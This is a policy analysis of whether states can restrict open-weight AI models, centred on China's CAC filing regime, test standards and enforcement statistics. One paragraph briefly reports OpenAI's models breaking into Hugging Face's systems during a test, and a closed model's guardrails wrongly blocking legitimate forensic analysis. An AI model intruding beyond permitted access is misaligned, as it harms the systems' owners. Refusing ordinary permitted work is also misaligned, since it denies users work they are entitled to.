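# Can a state registration regime restrict the domestic use of open-weight AI models?

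## What it takes to run an open-weight model, and where a state can step in

An open-weight model is a trained artificial intelligence model that its developer publishes as a set of files. Anyone can download the files and run the model without having an account with the developer or telling the developer anything. With the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude, the company instead keeps the files, and users send requests to its computers over the internet.

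Some governments want some control over who uses downloadable models within their borders. China requires developers to submit a model to its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before they offer it to the public. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts several measures that American officials suggested against Chinese models in the summer of 2026. A registration regime, in the broad sense, is any system that requires people to notify the state or get its approval before they publish a model, offer it to others or run it. When one company holds the model, the state knows whom to register. Once the files are public, there may be thousands of holders, many of them unknown and some of them abroad, and what registration can still achieve depends on how people get a model running.

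### Weights, and what a copy gives its holder

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output. A large model has billions or trillions of them, stored as ordinary files. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. Training is the expensive part. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights avoids that cost and pays only for inference.

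Bengio and colleagues also set out a scale of access. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Further along, they can use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the developer's computers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular task, but keep the weights private. Users can hold a copy of the model only when the weights are public.

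Public weights do not make a model open source in the usual sense, which also requires the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the standard definition requires. Many developers also attach conditions. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) describes some licences that allow almost any use, while the licence of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, requires a separate agreement from inference businesses above a $20 million threshold. Lambert added that courts have not tested many of these terms. A licence is a private contract between developer and user, so a state that wants to limit use cannot rely on it much.

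A developer that hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalous activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). It can do none of this for a downloaded copy. The holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms, combine it with other models and pass the result on without the developer knowing.

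Withdrawal fails for the same reason. A download site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has re-uploaded or kept. Updates have a similar problem. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope people switch.

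When a company hosts a model, a state can use the company's controls by ordering it to cut off a user, hand over its logs or retire the model. When someone runs a downloaded copy, there is no company between the user and the model to receive such an order.

### One model's route to its users

The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps. It launched the model on 24 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, the same eleven-day gap it had left in July with the previous version, Kimi K3. Until the weights came out, users had to go through Moonshot to use the model. After that, it was "available for independent deployment" (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

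Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public library of AI models, hosts the files. The model's page there, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes short instructions. One command installs vLLM, a free program for running models, and a second downloads the weights and starts a server. Any software on the same machine can then send requests to the model at a local address. The user does not have to give a name or a purpose to run either command.

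The hard part of running an open-weight model is having a computer with enough memory. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, put the model's files at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes with 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantisation, lets a model fit in less memory but reduces its quality somewhat. Developers now plan for this. According to NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 on its own site, Moonshot trained that model with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, which should keep the loss small. Even so, 问舟 observed that being able to download a model of this size is far from being able to run it at home, because consumer graphics cards cannot hold it.

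Most people who use Kimi K3.1 Pro will run it on someone else's hardware. People can use Moonshot's own service, pay a hosting provider (a company that stores model files for download or runs models for others), or self-host, which means running the downloaded model on computers they own or rent. They usually reach the model through an application, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, and may not know which model it uses.

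In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used a self-hosted model to analyse an intrusion by OpenAI's models, which had broken into its systems during a test. It first tried a closed American model, whose guardrails mistook the requests for hacking and blocked them. Just Security reports that it then completed the work by running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Z.ai's only role was publishing the model files.

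### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The main families are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. American firms that publish weights include Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and, since 1 December, Amazon, with a model named Ergo. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both.

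Restricting open-weight models would hardly be worth the trouble if they were weak. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

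Other measurements give longer gaps. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found an average gap of four months between January and May. The gap is larger for hacking skill. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), also from Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, matched the closed models of six to seven months before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in its tests of previous open models.

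The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. Three to seven months seems a fair summary for late 2026, though the lag is probably towards the upper end of that range, or beyond it, for abilities that public benchmarks measure badly.

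The models also vary widely in size, which determines who can run them. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion weights (or parameters), although Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the technical description that accompanies the model, puts the number active at any one step at 104 billion. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes Nanbeige 4.1, which has 3 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The survey also covers models with 30 billion, 105 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

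Small models are weaker, but by less than one might expect. On the index that Mozilla used, the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that runs on a single graphics card scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, a hobbyist today can run at home roughly what only the leading companies could offer in late 2025.

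### Four acts and six points of control

People often talk about "using" an open-weight model as if it were one activity. A law has to separate at least four:

- Publishing the weights, as Moonshot did on 4 November.
- Hosting them, which covers both storing the files for others to download and running the model for paying customers.
- Offering a service to the public, for instance a chatbot built on the model.
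- Running the model privately, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2.

One company can do several of these at once. Moonshot, for example, publishes weights, runs its models for customers and has a public app. A rule on one of these acts doesn't cover the others, which explains much of the confusion about "banning" or "registering" models. China's approval requirement applies to offering a model to the public, so it doesn't cover a firm that runs the same model for its own staff or a student who runs it on a laptop.

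Along the route from developer to user, a state has six places to act.

| Point of control | Who has to comply | What the state can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Services to the public | Companies that run chatbots and other apps | Registration or approval, with safety tests, before launch |
| The model's own training | Developers | Content limits in the weights themselves, so that they travel with each copy |
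| Downloads | Network operators | Blocks on the sites that hold the files |
| Publication and hosting | Developers, download sites, companies that run models for others | A licence before release, or removal of a model |
| Computers | Cloud companies and chip sellers | Checks on who the customer is, and limits on sales |
| Private use | Anyone with a copy | A licence to run the model, or an outright ban |

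The points where a state can step in differ in how many parties a regulator must watch and whether it can reach them. Few companies can train a large model, but the important ones may be in another country. Every country has some control over its own networks and cloud companies. Private users are all within the country, but there may be millions of them, and nothing distinguishes their computers from anyone else's.

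Western proposals mostly target publication, hosting and computers. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), considered bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step while watching for harm. The agency concluded at the time that the evidence did not justify restrictions. One of its objections, which applies to any national scheme, was that the risks would persist unless other countries capable of building such models restricted them too. Toh and Jain would go further and sort models into tiers. Small teaching models would stay open to everyone, more capable research models would require registration and proof of identity, and developers would not publish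 the weights of the most powerful systems.

### What "restrict" can mean

Whether these measures work depends on the government's aim. The least ambitious aim is to reduce the number of users. A government could track this with surveys like Mozilla's, download counts or traffic data, but all of these miss private copies. OpenRouter's data cover only the requests that pass through it, and one download can serve a whole company. If measured use fell after a new rule, the government could not tell from these figures how many users had stopped and how many had moved to their own machines.

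A state might instead accept that people use open models and try to keep the best ones from them. Its success would then be measured by the gap between the strongest model residents can run in practice and the strongest one available anywhere. Mozilla's figures suggest that a rule blocking access to servers but not to personal graphics cards would leave residents roughly 23 points below the leader, instead of ten.

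Delay is easier to measure because it can be counted in months. If open models trail closed ones by three months and a licensing procedure holds each release back for another six, law-abiding users end up nine months behind. A delay can help security by giving defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have the tools to exploit them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. But a licensing delay affects only people who wait for the licence, and attackers have little reason to wait.

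A state can also restrict use by making it more expensive, more difficult or legally riskier. Cost already holds people back without any law. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named anything else. A state adds to this when it forces users off a cheap hosted service and onto their own hardware, or when it penalizes use. The test is how much more money, effort and legal risk, including the chance of a fine, a resident faces to get the same output after the rule than before. NTIA recorded the argument that, for models trained on biological data, even a modest obstacle might stop some of the people who would misuse them.

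In its most demanding sense, restricting use means that nobody uses the model at all. A government that worries about what the general public reads may be satisfied with fewer users, but one that fears a single group with a weapon needs use to be close to zero. Under the strictest standard, a single running copy means the rule has failed. Because no one can recall published weights, this aim is realistic only before publication or for models so large that they need a data centre. A three-billion-parameter model fits on a memory stick, and it is hard to see how a state could check whether anyone was running it.

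## How China registers AI services

China requires companies to submit a model to the CAC before they offer it to the public. The country has no general AI law yet, though the state planning commission called in July 2026 for faster work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm 植德. For now the system rests on ministry rules, three sets of which matter for open-weight models.

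### Algorithm filing, deep synthesis and the Interim Measures

The first rules, in force since March 2022, deal with recommendation algorithms. They cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun. Under Article 24, a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must file its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service, so the filing is a notice after launch.

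The trigger phrase comes from an older rule on security assessments. 李 and 徐 quote the rule's list of services in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*. The list includes forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and mini-programs, and ends with any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people to act. It does not name chatbots, but in practice officials apply the phrase to nearly every generative AI product that the public can use.

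The second set of rules, in force since January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people. It puts duties on both the company that offers the service and the company that supplies the technology. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to other businesses.

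The third set is the Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other bodies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August (解 and 赵 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services with public opinion attributes to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. Before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, saying they lacked the permits to operate in China.

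Article 17 added little on paper, but practice changed a great deal. The best account of the change is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The lawyers described a "dual registration system". Algorithm filing continued and was largely a formality, but the CAC had added a second, much harder filing for generative models, in which officials test the model themselves, sometimes over several rounds. No regulation described this second filing, and one lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

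Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Sheehan's reading fits the evidence better for the more demanding filing. Bit Wise concluded that regulators get access to a model before launch and can keep it offline.

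### Public services and internal use

According to 解 and colleagues, the Interim Measures apply to providers that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content. They do not apply to anyone who researches and develops the technology, or uses it internally, without offering such a service to the domestic public.

The exemption does not depend on which model someone uses, so a company can run an American open-weight model for its own engineers even if nobody has filed that model in China.

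The word "public" is open to interpretation. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), written for a company that sells help with these filings, places staff-only use generally outside the system but advises a case-by-case assessment for closed services sold to other businesses. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read the scope fairly broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers. Article 17 sets no user threshold, but under the rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, a provider must submit a new safety assessment when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other triggers.

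### A filing from start to finish

The Guangzhou city government sets out the procedure in a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. A company usually begins with the algorithm filing, through a national website. The CAC approves the company's identity, then reviews the algorithm. The company uploads a signed commitment, a description of its safety management, a self-assessment report and a proposed public explanation of how the algorithm works.

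The model filing goes through the provincial cyberspace office:

1. The company notifies the office and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents. They include the form, a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its data labellers follow, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also has to describe its training data.
3. It tests the model itself and sets up accounts for the officials.
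4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
5. The provincial office passes the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical evaluation.
6. If the CAC approves, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. If not, the company has to start the filing over.

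The company has to supply two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters switched on and one without them. The second lets officials see what the model produces by itself. It is the better guide to what someone who downloads the model will get, because the filters run on the company's servers and are not part of the weights.

Once a service is running, it must show the name of the model it uses and the filing number in a prominent place or on its product page. The CAC restates this requirement in its bimonthly notices.

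Lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024 gave less consistent accounts than the one from Guangzhou. Some said the provinces ran tests, others that they only forwarded papers to Beijing, and others that the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing. One lawyer said that no company exactly fails, because it can always adjust its model and try again, though some spend a long time doing so.

### What the tests measure

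The benchmark is a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism or harming the national image. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of individuals' rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A company builds its own banks of test questions around these risks and updates them at least monthly.

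| What the test checks | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content in answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
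| Training data, for each type such as text or images | None | At least 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

A model could give unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still meet the 90% mark. But the mark applies to the model's own output before any filtering, so a company cannot meet it by blocking unsafe answers before users see them. Meeting it does not establish whether the safe behaviour will last after someone downloads and retrains the model.

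The two refusal tests work against each other. The easiest way to keep a model from saying something forbidden about Chinese politics is to make it refuse to discuss the subject. But a model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the questions it is required to answer, which include ones on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". To pass, the developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which takes more work than writing a list of banned words.

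Only the 90% mark appears in the standard's main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. The standard is also formally a recommendation. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explains that the prefix "GB/T" marks national standards that companies may choose whether to follow. But its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, and a company that ignored it would presumably have difficulty with the provincial office. What officials ask in their own tests is not public, but the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise all expected content control to be a central focus.

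### When registration is enough

Many companies never go through a full filing because they use a model that someone else has filed. For an application that directly calls a filed model "through an API or other means", the CAC lets the local office handle a lighter procedure called registration. The application gets an online launch number instead of a filing number and must display it in the same way. Guangzhou's guide doesn't require a safety assessment report for registration, since the model has already been reviewed.

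According to Sabio, a product is likely to qualify for the lighter procedure if its model is on the CAC's list, the application reaches the model through an authorised channel, and the company does not train, fine-tune, merge or otherwise alter it. Writing prompts and designing an interface do not count as altering the model. Connecting the model to a company's own documents, so that it can look things up while answering, may also be acceptable, but Sabio advises asking the local office first. The lighter procedure still takes several weeks to several months.

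It is harder to tell whether an open-weight model needs a full filing. A company that downloads the weights of a filed model and runs it unchanged on its own servers for the public could argue that it is using the filed model by "other means". Sabio thinks a full filing is more likely to be necessary for any open model that a company deploys independently for public use, and for any model with altered weights. There is a practical case for the stricter reading, since the company that filed the model has no control over a self-hosted copy and the regulator would have only the new operator to deal with.

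TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, stated that a provider building on a third party's foundation model "shall use a foundation model that has been filed". Read literally, this stopped Chinese companies from building public services on Llama, the open-weight model family from the American company Meta, unless someone had filed it. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the clause. Geopolitechs saw this as a clear policy change after criticism from industry and experts, and concluded that providers could now fine-tune models such as Llama 3 and offer services on them.

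The final text of the 2025 standard does not require services to use a filed base model. It only recommends that a service with an interactive interface disclose which foundation model it uses, and this disclosure is optional in the assessment.

The standard no longer bans unfiled base models, but some of the ban's effect may remain. A company that builds on an unfiled foreign model still faces more work, because it cannot use the registration route and has to file the model as its own. It may also struggle to complete the filing, which asks about training data. As Mozilla found, developers of open-weight models rarely publish how they assembled theirs. A company can document the data it used for fine-tuning, but it can hardly vouch for trillions of words that an American developer collected years earlier. The published rules don't make clear how strictly a provincial office would insist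 on this information.

### Models in government offices

The requirement to use a filed model still applies more clearly in government offices. In early 2025, governments in Guangdong, Jiangsu and elsewhere announced that their service systems had connected to DeepSeek's models, and universities were installing the models locally. 李 and 徐 describe this rapid adoption, including an assistant that Zhejiang University built on DeepSeek-V3.

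In October 2025, the CAC and the NDRC, the state planning commission, issued guidelines on how government departments should deploy and use large AI models. For common tasks such as answering questions or drafting documents, departments should adopt "only market-tested model products and services that have been filed". For specialised work, such as predicting market risks, they may train their own models on expert data. Counties and lower levels should in principle use the models and computers of the government above them and not build their own. Any department that offers a model to the public must follow the Interim Measures, as other providers must.

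The guidelines cover internal use, which the Interim Measures do not. As employer and buyer, the state can tell its own offices what to install without needing power over private users. The guidelines are a "basic reference" for departments and carry no penalties. Private companies remain free to run models that government offices should not.

### Models inside phones and laptops

The list of filed services had nothing made specifically for phones until 15 July 2026, when the CAC published the first seven on-device services, in which the model runs on the user's own phone. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) names the companies as Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Three more phone services completed their filings in September and October.

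Apple's case shows that the CAC can divide these filings by device. The July filing, made by Apple's Shanghai development company, covered only iPhones. On 9 November the Shanghai cyberspace office announced that the filing now covered iPads and Mac laptops too, according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). Some features had opened to testers five days earlier, and Apple planned the public release for December. Alibaba has announced that its Qwen models will provide some of the service's features, and Reuters reported in August that Apple had also trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support.

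An on-device model is hard to regulate because it can answer without sending anything to a server. The 2025 standard therefore puts some of the controls on the device. The user must activate the service through official channels. The device must have a safety module that checks generated content, for instance against a keyword library, and keeps a log that can be uploaded when the device is online or exported locally. The manufacturer must update the keywords when the device is online, push security fixes and remind users who have not updated for a long time.

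These rules extend the registration regime to hardware that individuals own. They work because the manufacturer installed the model and can still send updates to it. If the laptop's owner downloads a different open-weight model and runs it with free software, the manufacturer's safety module does not apply to that model.

### How many services have filed

The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives running totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. Earlier totals come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and Sabio.

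| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not reported |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings have grown more than sixfold since August 2024, but registrations are now growing faster. The local offices added 357 registrations in the four months to the end of October, almost as many as in the twelve months before that (365), while the CAC added 257 filings. More and more new products are applications built on a model that another company has filed. This should suit the regulator, since each of those applications depends on a supplier it already knows. It also eases the load on the CAC, which one lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 was struggling to keep up with full filings. A 2026 campaign that targeted missing filings and registrations may explain part of the rise.

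The totals are a poor guide to how many services remain unregistered. The CAC lists only successful filings, so outsiders cannot work out a pass rate. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which around 45% had completed a filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, because research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them. The totals also count services, not models or users, so they exclude private copies of models.

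### One open model, five users

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a small language model and also runs a filed service on it. Five others then use the same model.

If a company fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own conversations and offers it to the public as a chatbot website, the developer's filing does not cover that service. The company has to file its algorithm, put its modified model through the provincial and national tests, and display its own filing number. It also has to label what the model generates, under rules in force since September 2025. It would probably need the full filing even if it ran the model unchanged.

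A language-learning app that sends its users' sentences to the developer's filed service through an API, without modifying the model's weights, must register with the local cyberspace office. It displays the model's name and its launch number, and may also have to file its algorithm. If the app later switches to an unfiled overseas model, it loses the basis for its registration.

If a hospital installs the model on its own servers to help doctors draft notes, the public cannot use it, so the Interim Measures do not apply and the hospital files nothing. The general laws on data and personal information still govern its use of patient records. The hospital may have to register or file if it gives patients a chat window. Two provincial hospitals, in Gansu and Jiangsu, appear among the applications registered in May and June 2026, but a hospital that offered patients its self-hosted copy would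 more likely need a full filing, with extra safeguards for medical information. If it shared the tool with a few other hospitals, it would be running a closed service, for which the rules are unclear, and would do well to ask the local office.

A phone maker that compresses the model and builds it into its phones' assistant needs a full filing because it sells the phones to the public, even though all the computing happens on the device. It also has to provide the activation step, the on-device safety module, the logs and the updates. If it wants the same assistant on its tablets, Apple's example suggests it will have to extend the filing.

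A student who downloads the weights and runs them on a laptop for help with essays offers no service to anyone, so the rules require no filing, test or displayed filing number. The rules would apply if the student put the model on a web page for anyone to use, because the standard's definition of a service provider includes individuals. The student would then need the same filing as the chatbot company, including a safety assessment and a bank of 2,000 test questions. Taking the page down would end that duty, and the student could keep using the model on the laptop.

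## What Chinese enforcement has reached

If the student put the model on a public web page without filing, the page would work, because the filing system doesn't prevent an unfiled service from starting. Enforcement could begin only after someone found the page.

### Finding and stopping an unfiled service

Local cyberspace offices do most of the searching for violations. The CAC described their methods in a 6 July 2026 statement on its campaign against AI abuses, published in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The CAC opened a special channel for public reports, and Jiangsu's office added its own for five kinds of violation, including poisoned training data and unlabelled AI-generated content. Beijing's office follows up leads and also uses routine patrols, technical screening and platforms' self-inspections. Guangdong officials combine technical sweeps with manual review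 and site visits, and summon companies to question and warn them.

App stores can check compliance more easily, because a reviewer can ask for the filing or launch number and look it up on the CAC's public list. Huawei added a review of filing and labelling to its store during the 2026 campaign. By September, according to a second CAC statement (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, 2026), Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo had set strict entry rules for developers and were spot-checking apps already on sale. App stores are the only place where the filing rule can stop a service before it has any users. But a store checks only the apps it lists, and an operator can put the same chatbot on a website.

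Platforms check the products that other people build on them. Many of the products Chinese regulators call "AI agents" are chat characters or assistants on a company's platform, and the platform can delete them without involving the regulator. In 2025, the CAC also told local offices to cut off the marketing and traffic channels of non-compliant products, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*.

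An office that finds a violation often asks for corrections first. The CAC's September statement lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as measures against operators that refuse. In November 2025, Shanghai's regulator told app stores to take down 54 apps and penalised three service sites that had refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025).

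All of this enforcement depends on the service being public. The Interim Measures exempt private installations, which have no app store listing for reviewers to check and no outside users to report them.

### Penalties on record

Chinese regulators have penalised services specifically for missing registration, but published accounts are limited. In June 2025, TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that three services in the city had been penalised for failing to meet registration requirements. By then, 82 large models and 87 applications had registered there. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reported that Chongqing regulators penalised four AI service providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law.

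Neither account names the services or the models they used. Any of the seven services could have run a downloaded open-weight model, but clearly documented penalties against services that did so are hard to find.

The better-known cases involve access to American models. Digital Watch's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access* reports that the CAC publicly named intermediaries that helped people in China reach ChatGPT, while local authorities penalised several website operators for offering such services without authorisation. At about the same time, OpenAI was restricting access to its API from mainland China. An unfiled service that depends on a foreign company's API can therefore lose its model even if no Chinese official notices it, whereas no supplier can cut off a service that runs downloaded weights.

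Other agencies punish some of the same businesses under other laws. The State Administration for Market Regulation fined Shanghai Shangyun Internet Technology 62,692.70 yuan, about $9,000, for a WeChat service that posed as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT and charged users for conversations. SIA's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services* cites the Anti-Unfair Competition Law as the legal basis. Digital Watch's *Fake DeepSeek and ChatGPT services draw penalties in China* reports that the agency also fined companies that impersonated DeepSeek. A company that ran the real DeepSeek weights under its own brand would have avoided the charge of deceiving customers but would still have needed to file.

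A $9,000 fine probably does little to deter a service that earns money. Losing a store listing or a WeChat account seems likely to hurt more. Legislators have since amended the Cybersecurity Law. The new version, in force since 1 January 2026, introduced graduated fines and raised the maximum for operators of critical infrastructure from one million yuan to ten million, though few chatbot start-ups fall into that category.

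### The Alien Chat convictions

A trial court convicted the two main operators of Alien Chat, an app that offered "intimate companionship" with AI characters, of producing obscene materials for profit. Many users' conversations with the characters contained explicit descriptions of sex. The court sentenced one operator to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months, and both appealed. 植德's January 2026 digest calls this China's first case of an AI service provider convicted over pornographic content.

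The main issue in the case is who produced the material, since the model writes replies to users' messages and the operators may never see either. According to press reports that 植德 summarises, the trial court relied on the Interim Measures to treat "generating" content as "producing" it. It also attributed the model's unpredictability to the developers' lack of substantive control. Technical questions left for the appeal included why the model wrote sexual content and how much the prompts had contributed to it. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026. No judgment appears to have been published.

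The reported charge was obscenity, not failure to file. The court used the registration rules to decide what an operator is responsible for. Lawyers at 植德 thought that basing a criminal offence on a duty in ministry rules needed careful argument. Filing would give an operator limited protection against such a charge, because officials test a service before launch and the operator can rewrite its prompts afterwards.

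The same month, a civil court drew on the same rules and reached a result more favorable to the provider. A user had sued a chatbot company for 9,999 yuan because its model described a nonexistent university campus and then generated a promise of compensation for the mistake. The Hangzhou Internet Court relied on the Interim Measures to classify generative AI as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault and dismissed the claim. Chinese courts have evidently not settled how far providers are liable for what their models generate.

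The Ministry of Public Security's draft law on cybercrime, published for comment on 31 January 2026, would require AI service providers to detect and block users who commit crimes through the service or generate malicious code in bulk. Providers would also have to keep records and report to the authorities.

### What the campaigns counted

Most enforcement takes place in campaigns, during which local offices focus on one theme for a few weeks or months. The CAC started a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI on 30 April 2025 (Wininger, 2025, *China Launches Special Campaign*). Its first phase covered illegal AI applications and the labelling of AI-generated content. A four-month campaign that started on 30 April 2026 would also check whether large models had complied with registration, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

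Smaller enforcement efforts continued between the larger ones. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) noted a marked increase in AI enforcement in November and December 2025. The broadcasting regulator spent January 2026 clearing AI-altered versions of classic dramas from video platforms. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) reported that in February the cyberspace authorities announced they had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in an action on missing labels.

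The CAC has published three sets of results for the two main campaigns:

| Date of report | What it covers | Products, websites or apps dealt with | Items removed | Accounts dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | First phase, 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| 6 July 2026 | First phase, 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | Second phase, 2026 | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

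The CAC's September figures must cover only the second phase of the 2026 campaign, because the number of items removed is lower than the July figure. The CAC's statement nevertheless describes them as cumulative "so far", and Xinhua's English account, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), presents them as results of the whole campaign. On that reading, the two phases together dealt with about 16,400 products, websites and apps, removed about 11.6 million items and acted against about 75,000 accounts, provided that the CAC did not count anything in both phases.

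In 2025, the word "product" included mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat), web applications and agents. The July 2026 figure covers websites, apps and agents. A chat character that a user set up in minutes may thus count the same as a company's chatbot with a million users. The September figure covers "websites, applications and so on" without mentioning agents, which may be one reason it is so much smaller. The two phases also had different targets. The first concentrated on the AI services themselves, and the second on false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors.

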